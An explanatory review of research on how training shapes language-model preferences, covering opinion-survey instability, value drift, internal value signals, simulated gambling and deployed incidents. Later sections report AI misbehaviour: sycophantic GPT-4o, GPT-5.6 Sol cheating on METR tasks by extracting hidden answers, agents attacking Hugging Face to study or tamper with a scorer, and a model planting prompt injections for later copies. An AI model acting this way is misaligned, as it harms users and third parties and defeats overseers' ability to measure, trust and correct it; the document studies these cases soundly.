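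Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability in answers to opinion surveys. They put 180 questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" down to "not at all important" or the other way, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the words. Neither change should matter, but all five models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries. Two researchers who used different formats might therefore conclude that the same model resembled different countries.

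Part of the disagreement is about what an order effect means. Mazeika and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes picked the same letter after the two outcomes were swapped. They argued that a model does this when it is indifferent and has no other way to express it. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted utilities predict new choices markedly better across a wide range of models. The improvement shows that the letter carried little information about the outcomes, but it is weaker evidence of indifference because a simple bias towards one letter would also produce it.

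That argument predates Khan and colleagues' paper and does not answer their other objection, that forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a preference. In a case study, they report that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* fail to replicate when a model may say it is indifferent. An indifferent model may still be coherent, because a ranking can contain ties. The objection is more damaging to claims about particular preferences, such as the one about Japanese and American lives, because a model that leans slightly one way when forced to choose can say it is indifferent when given that option.

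Sometimes a change of wording reverses the majority choice. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a vote in which each participant's interest could conflict with the group's. The paper describes the same decision in two logically equivalent ways and reports that the models chose one option in 4.3% of trials under one description and 68.8% under the other. Averaging the two rates would give 37% and hide this difference.

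A model's estimates of how much things are worth can be inconsistent even when its ranking of them is consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for a pair of headphones and $20 for a lamp, then exchanging the lamp for the headphones should be worth $10 to them. The models' answers broke rules like this so badly that no single utility function could summarise them accurately. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result does not directly contradict the finding that rankings fitted to models' own preferences are highly accurate. But it suggests caution about calculations that use the size of a utility, such as exchange rates.

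### Offering models what they prefer

People usually work harder for a prize they prefer, and Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do too. They told a model that it was competing to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if its entry won. One prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and an otherwise identical prompt offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had offered, then judged which piece of writing was better.

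Across 8,400 pairs, the writing done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the tasks and judges could detect a difference in quality.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
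| Urges the model to do its best | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funds something harmful | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% |

The models were therefore able to write better, and the judges could tell when they did. A harmful outcome made the writing worse, so the models did not ignore the sponsor's offer. But companies train models to avoid helping with harm, and the worse writing may come from that training rather than from the models weighing outcomes.

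A model might also have treated the sponsor as fictional, so that even a strong preference would give it no reason to try harder. The experiment cannot rule this out, though the original ranking also came from imaginary outcomes. At a minimum, a ranking can predict 94% of a model's choices between descriptions without predicting how well the model works for the outcomes described. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not be taken as evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings.

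### The training stage that sets a model's stances

These measurements don't show where a preference came from. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resembled one another. They suspected the cause was pre-training, in which models learn to predict text from largely overlapping collections. Companies then train models in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

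Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both of these later stages. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and two of the researchers agreed with its judgement in 92% of a sample of 100.

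Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' stances, in a direction that depended on the training examples. The researchers trained the models on two public datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model that tended to avoid taking sides, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca contains answers generated by a program, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, most of it within the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, its probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but its probability of a supportive one rose by 15 points.

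The researchers then applied three methods of preference optimisation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a reward model and a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both changes against the starting model. SimPO also trains directly on pairs of answers but doesn't compare them with the starting model, and its updates weaken once the better answer leads by a set margin.

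On two widely used datasets, Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal. This fits most of their figures, but support on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had added to support for immigration.

The changes are probably small because the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same side and differ more in length, tone and style. If both answers to a question favour immigration, training the model to prefer the clearer one is unlikely to change its stance much.

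To test this explanation, the researchers had a larger model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They always marked the supportive answer as better in one version of the data, and the opposed answer as better in the other. For the smaller Llama model on immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points when the data favoured support. When the data favoured opposition, the model shifted towards opposition, but this did not become its dominant stance. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO changed support by no more than 2 points in either version.

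PPO, the only one of the three methods that trains on an explicit reward, changed stances little, but reducing its KL penalty allowed larger shifts. The small effect therefore depends on a setting that developers choose. Long reinforcement learning on graded tasks may also have different effects, as the grader's growing influence during o3's training suggests.

In the experiment, stances from supervised fine-tuning survived preference optimisation on ordinary data, but that data rarely contradicted them. The maze agents likewise kept their attraction to blue diamonds under conditions that did little to test it. When the new data did contradict a stance, the outcome depended on the training method and on how strongly the model already leaned the other way.

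Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less inclined than smaller models to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. They note that this does not show that current models resist such changes. Testing that would require training the models further and measuring which preferences remain.

### An internal signal of expected success

A model's answers may not show everything training has changed, so researchers also look for preferences in its internal activity. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for something like the value learned in reinforcement learning, which is an estimate of how well things are going. They used 300 scripted conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. In conversations where the player had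 worked out the rule, they took the model's average internal activity just after the text satisfied the rule and subtracted the average just before. The difference is a direction in the space of the model's activity, and they measured how far later activity pointed along it.

The measure carried over to other tasks. On competition math problems, it was higher when the model said its answer was correct, and it dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Pushing the activity along this direction made the model doubt itself less and write code with fewer comments, and pushing it the other way made the model backtrack more.

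They then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from a short list. One copy might learn to choose "accordion" over "dolphin", "broccoli" and "bolt cutter". After training, the copies chose their word in 88% of tests, up from 27%. The share of trials in which that word also had the highest internal value rose from 21%, about chance level, to 36.2%, with increases in 44 of the 50 copies. The training objective did not include this internal measure, so training on choices alone had changed it.

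The side effects extended to unrelated work. When a copy had to use its favoured word in the names of functions and variables, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as it did when the researchers pushed it towards high value. Other words did not have this effect. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the measure as confidence in the model's own course of action, so its rise to 36.2% does not show how much the copies came to want their word. The measure rose when the model itself produced the word but hardly changed when the word appeared in the user's list, where a desirable option should already stand out. Boosting the measure for a listed word also did not make the model choose it more often. A different direction, taken from the contrast between before and after the player first received approval, did influence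 which word the model chose.

The two percentages also differ too much for the measure to explain the choices. If a copy chooses its word in 88% of trials and that word has the highest value in 36%, in at least 52% of trials it chooses the word even though another has a higher value. The coin-seeking agent had a similar mismatch between its stored values and its actions. The experiment covers one fairly small model trained on pairs of words, and it did not include further training of the copies to test whether either change would last.

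Post-training can unintentionally alter the same signal. The released version of Qwen3-8B had low internal values before answering politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, but the version that had only been pre-trained did not. The model had apparently become less confident on these topics, which is different from forming an opinion about them.

### Slot machines and self-chosen bets

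Repeated gambling is one way to study choices that build on one another. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025, since revised), Lee, Shin and colleagues gave six language models $100 and a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average and the best policy was to stop at once. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100.

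All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets (5% to 72%) than when the bets were fixed (0% to 3.1%). Models also raised their bets after losses. When they were free to choose, the bet as a share of the remaining money rose by 58% on average after a single loss. With fixed bets it rose by 10% without any decision by the model, because $10 is a tenth of $100 and a ninth of $90.

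Free bets can also be larger bets, so the researchers ran further games in which both groups faced the same maximum. Across three of the models, those that could bet any amount up to the maximum still went bankrupt more often than those that had to bet all of it, by 7 to 45 percentage points. To find out which freedom mattered, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B one more choice at a time:

| What the model could choose | Games ending in bankruptcy |
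|---|---|
| Nothing, as every bet was $70 | 2% |
| One bet of up to $70, kept for the whole game | 5% |
| A new bet of up to $70 in each round | 85% |
| A new bet of up to the full $100 in each round | 80% |

With a fixed $70 bet, the model usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could revise the bet, it played about 16 rounds. Being able to revise the bet seems to do harm by keeping the model in a losing game.

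Asking models to set their own targets had a separate effect. In a second task, models could leave safely or choose among three losing gambles with different degrees of risk. Setting a target raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%, and the models raised their targets during play in nearly half of the games. Telling them to maximise their money made no difference to bankruptcies in this task.

The researchers also found internal activity associated with bold betting in two open models. Adding a pattern built from the model's own bold and cautious bets raised its wagers, and removing it lowered them. A program could predict how aggressively the model was betting from a different pattern, but that pattern had no such effect on the wagers. As with the favoured words, activity that predicts a tendency does not necessarily cause it.

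### Why a prompt cannot reveal a learned compulsion

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to label a pattern of choices and make no claim about craving. Their models chased losses and raised their own targets, which clinicians treat as signs of pathological gambling. But the experiment could not have created a compulsion through reward, because it did not train the models. Wins and losses reached a model only as text, and its parameters did not change during a game. Each game also began afresh, so past wins could not influence a model's later games as they can for a person who has gambled for years.

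The models may have learned a tendency to gamble in their earlier training, but the experiment compares prompts and betting rules, not training histories. Llama had the same parameters when it went bankrupt in 2% of games as when it did so in 85%. Its tendency to keep betting when it could change its stake might come from rewards, from stories about gamblers in its pre-training text, or from poor reasoning about odds, and any of these would lead to the same behavior in the games.

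Betting until bankrupt is also a sign of compulsion only if the model gives weight to its balance, which the study did not establish. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that showed a gap. This suggests that some of the losses came from how the models understood the task, because telling compulsive gamblers that the odds are bad rarely stops them from betting.

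To test whether reward can create a gambling compulsion, researchers would have to vary the reward. They could train one copy of a model on a game in which large bets pay off and another on a game in which stopping pays off, then freeze their weights and give both copies identical prompts in a new game with stated odds. If the first copy bet more, the difference in training would be the cause. To judge whether it had a compulsion, researchers would also have to see whether it kept betting when that meant losing something it had given up other rewards to keep in other situations.

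## Observations of deployed systems

Companies that run AI products change the rewards used to train their models in many of their updates, and hundreds of millions of people then use the updated models. This resembles the experiment that the gambling study lacked, because the reward varies and there is a record of the models' behaviour. But a company rarely trains a second copy with the old reward for comparison, and outsiders learn most of what changed from the company itself.

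### A habit that began with one writing style

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked how often the model used certain stock phrases, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the company to include those words. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and the company was not greatly alarmed.

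Mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when, according to Gizmodo, some users complained of seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation. A second analysis found that the word was concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, which instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

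That ratio does not measure the effect of any reward, because the instruction itself encourages whimsical language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than others do. OpenAI therefore compared how each reward signal used in training had scored answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that did not. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out by scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

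If the signal neither favoured nor penalised creatures, the figure should be near 50%. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures, and a split at least that favourable would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI picked out this signal after examining several, which makes a chance result more likely than that, but the preference is still unlikely to be an accident. The percentage does not measure how strong the preference was, but a weak one may have been enough, as it was for the reward model that filled a counsellor's replies with "Okay".

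### From the reward to the next model

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, so it does not directly explain mentions of goblins elsewhere. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared through training, with and without the instruction, and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

A word's use can grow by the same proportion in two styles even when the absolute increases are very different. Suppose "goblin" appears in 8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of others, and training doubles the odds of the word everywhere. The rates become about 15% and 0.2%. The word then appears in about 70 more of every thousand Nerdy answers but only about one more of every thousand others, yet its rate has also roughly doubled where nobody rewarded it. Updates to parameters that influence word choice under every instruction would produce this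 pattern.

OpenAI attributes what happened next to a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some rewarded answers contain the word "goblin", the next round of training teaches the word directly, without any further reward for it. The company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The same habit extended to "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

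A model that perfectly imitated a random sample of its predecessor's answers would use "goblin" exactly as often as its predecessor did. The habit could grow if the developers' choice of examples favoured answers that mention creatures. If such answers were 1.5 times as likely to be chosen, a rate of 0.2% would reach about 0.7% after three rounds. The habit could also grow if examples written in the Nerdy style were used to train ordinary answers.

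OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4's use of creature words fell. Nerdy had produced two thirds of the mentions, so retiring it should remove most of them regardless of what the model had learned. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

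As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording, which bans mentions of goblins and related creatures unless the user's question clearly calls for them. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the parameters that produce it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references.

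The company's evidence is stronger for some parts of this story than for others.

| Step | What OpenAI observed | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours creature words | Answers with the words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets | The words helped to earn the score, and were not just common in playful answers |
| The reward makes them more frequent | Mentions rose in training with the Nerdy instruction | They would not have risen without the reward |
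| The habit spreads | Mentions rose by a similar proportion without the instruction | Nerdy training caused the rise elsewhere |
| The habit enters new training data | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples contained the words | Earlier models wrote them because of the reward |
| The next model acquires it | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 | The recycled examples contributed to the increase |

The third inference matters most for the spread of learned behaviour, but some other change to the training could have made the words more common in both conditions at once. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to repeat the run without the Nerdy reward and check whether the words still spread, and it reports no such run. The causal explanation is plausible and fits everything observed, but each step in it could be less certain than the full account suggests.

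It is also unclear whether this case shows persistence. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the fault, so its own training may have included the faulty reward. If so, the habit did not have to survive the reward's removal. If the recycled examples were responsible, the habit survived through imitation rather than as a stored value, because imitation strengthens whatever the earlier model wrote, regardless of how that writing was rewarded.

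### A controlled test of the spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the goblin case with two small open models. They trained copies on answers that always included "Goblin", each copy under one fixed instruction, and then counted the word under other instructions. When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit carried over to the others, with one model using the word in 60.1% of answers under that instruction and 50.5% under the rest. When the training instruction was one called Playful Mentor, the gap was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to that instruction.

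The apparent conflict with OpenAI's account comes from a difference in measures. Judged by the gap in rates between styles, OpenAI's mentions of goblins also stayed mostly in the Nerdy style. A rate of one or two in a thousand elsewhere would look like almost no spread in a laboratory test, but at ChatGPT's traffic it produces a great many mentions.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8 when they first trained a model on goblin answers with no special instruction and then trained it again under other instructions. This lends some support to the feedback loop. Once fine-tuning examples have put creature words into ordinary answers, later rewarding those words in one style may spread them much further than it would have before.

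These copies learned by imitating data in which every answer contained the word, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that only favoured it. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a faulty grader that a model could satisfy by writing its own empty test. The model cheated in 49.8% of answers under the instruction used in training and in 53.6% under one that forbade cheating. The researchers then added a penalty for changes in how the model answered prompts with no special instruction. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less in every condition, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. Reinforcement can therefore teach a behaviour that spreads beyond the context in which it was trained, though a developer has some control over whether it does.

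### Thumbs-up as a reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and its behaviour drifted in a way that could hurt people. The new version was markedly sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them whether or not they deserved it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

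The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. This is often a sensible proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI trains on a weighted mixture of signals, and it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If feedback has half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever feedback has more than a third of the weight. This happens without either signal becoming less accurate, and a developer who tested the new feedback signal at a low weight would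 have seen nothing wrong.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations were generally good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the testers' doubts.

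Unlike most evidence from deployed systems, an A/B test has a control group. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they measure much of what the reward had trained the model to increase. The monitor in the experiment on legal writing had the same problem.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Restoring the old version brought back what OpenAI describes as more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem. The rollback does not show which part of the update was responsible, because the changes also covered ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data. OpenAI describes its account of how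 the changes combined as an early assessment.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little more than that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows the field, called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the second explanation, which he compared to the report engineers write after an outage.

Controlled studies make the role of user feedback more credible. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more. OpenAI responded to the episode partly by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If people trust an assistant more because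 it flatters them, measuring long-term satisfaction could also reward flattery.

Users' later behaviour complicates the idea of a single intended goal. When GPT-5 arrived later in 2025, many users complained that it lacked the manner of GPT-4o, which they had become attached to. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI first restored GPT-4o for paying users and then announced a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. This shows that a company and its users can disagree about what good behaviour is, and a reward drawn from users will follow the users' view. It doesn't show that users wanted the flattery back, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering update from the model they were attached to.

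### How cheating changes a measurement

The A/B test misled OpenAI because it had the same weakness as the reward. A test of ability can mislead in another way if the model gets its score without doing the task.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

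The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same behaviour therefore gives results that differ by a factor of at least 24. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and that it solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its 50% horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the four cheating attempts are left out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

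Each choice also assumes something about what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheat as a failure, METR's usual practice, assumes that the model would not otherwise have solved the task. Excluding cheats avoids that assumption, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest could be too high if some cheating went unnoticed, or too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly.

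METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats. Cheating is still a problem for anyone who tracks drift by watching scores, because scores can rise whether a model is getting better at programming or at cheating.

### The motive behind the Hugging Face attack

METR's measurement shows that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, but not why. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would decide whether each agent had passed, rather than by the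 more obvious goal of getting the answers.

Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they could not have passed by working honestly. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some mentioned solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

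We would expect a reward-seeker to take an interest in the scorer, and this interest is consistent with the grader's growing influence on o3 during training. But some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score should have refused, unless it believed it had already lost, as some apparently did. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents as generally inclined to help one another. The agents' reasoning fits a mixture of motives better than the pursuit of reward alone.

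The investigators inferred this largely from the agents' written reasoning, which is an incomplete guide to their motives. Identifying a motive also doesn't establish where it came from. Nobody compared these agents with copies trained on different rewards, and many kinds of agent would take an interest in a scorer they had to get past to reach their assigned goal. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

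### Which cases come to light

OpenAI noticed the mentions of goblins because they stand out in advice about software. If the same reward had raised the use of "perhaps" by 175%, or made the model slightly too ready to accept a user's premise, the drift might have had larger effects and gone unnoticed. Even the goblins were first counted only because one researcher remembered seeing a few. Known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often rewards have side effects, or what a typical side effect looks like.

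Wu and colleagues reviewed user complaints about models from eight developers. They point out that complaints cannot establish how common a habit is, because nobody knows how many conversations produced them. They also found few comparable measurements of the newest models. A percentage increase doesn't show how common a habit is either, unless the starting rate is known. A 175% rise could take a word from 0.01% of answers to 0.0275%, or from 10% to 27.5%.

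The companies hold the records that would settle such questions, and they choose which cases to publish. The goblin case is unusually complete, but it is also funny, mostly harmless and solved. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and said it would publish future reports sooner, whether or not it had explained or fixed the behaviour. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes one incident in which an unreleased model summarised its work during training so that it could continue later. In 27 cases, the summary contained what amounted to a prompt injection, an instruction planted to steer whichever copy of the model read it next. Earlier publication should reduce the bias towards incidents with tidy explanations, but OpenAI still chooses which incidents to publish.

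Outside investigators also depend on the companies. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could remove non-public information from the later report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators of that attack had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and the report on the attack says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. These disclosures make the findings more credible, but METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

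Deployed systems reveal behaviour that small experiments would miss, including rare habits and the effects of flattery on people who take their advice. Incident records are harder to interpret when incidents become less frequent. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the misconduct. If a later model showed far less misconduct, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection.
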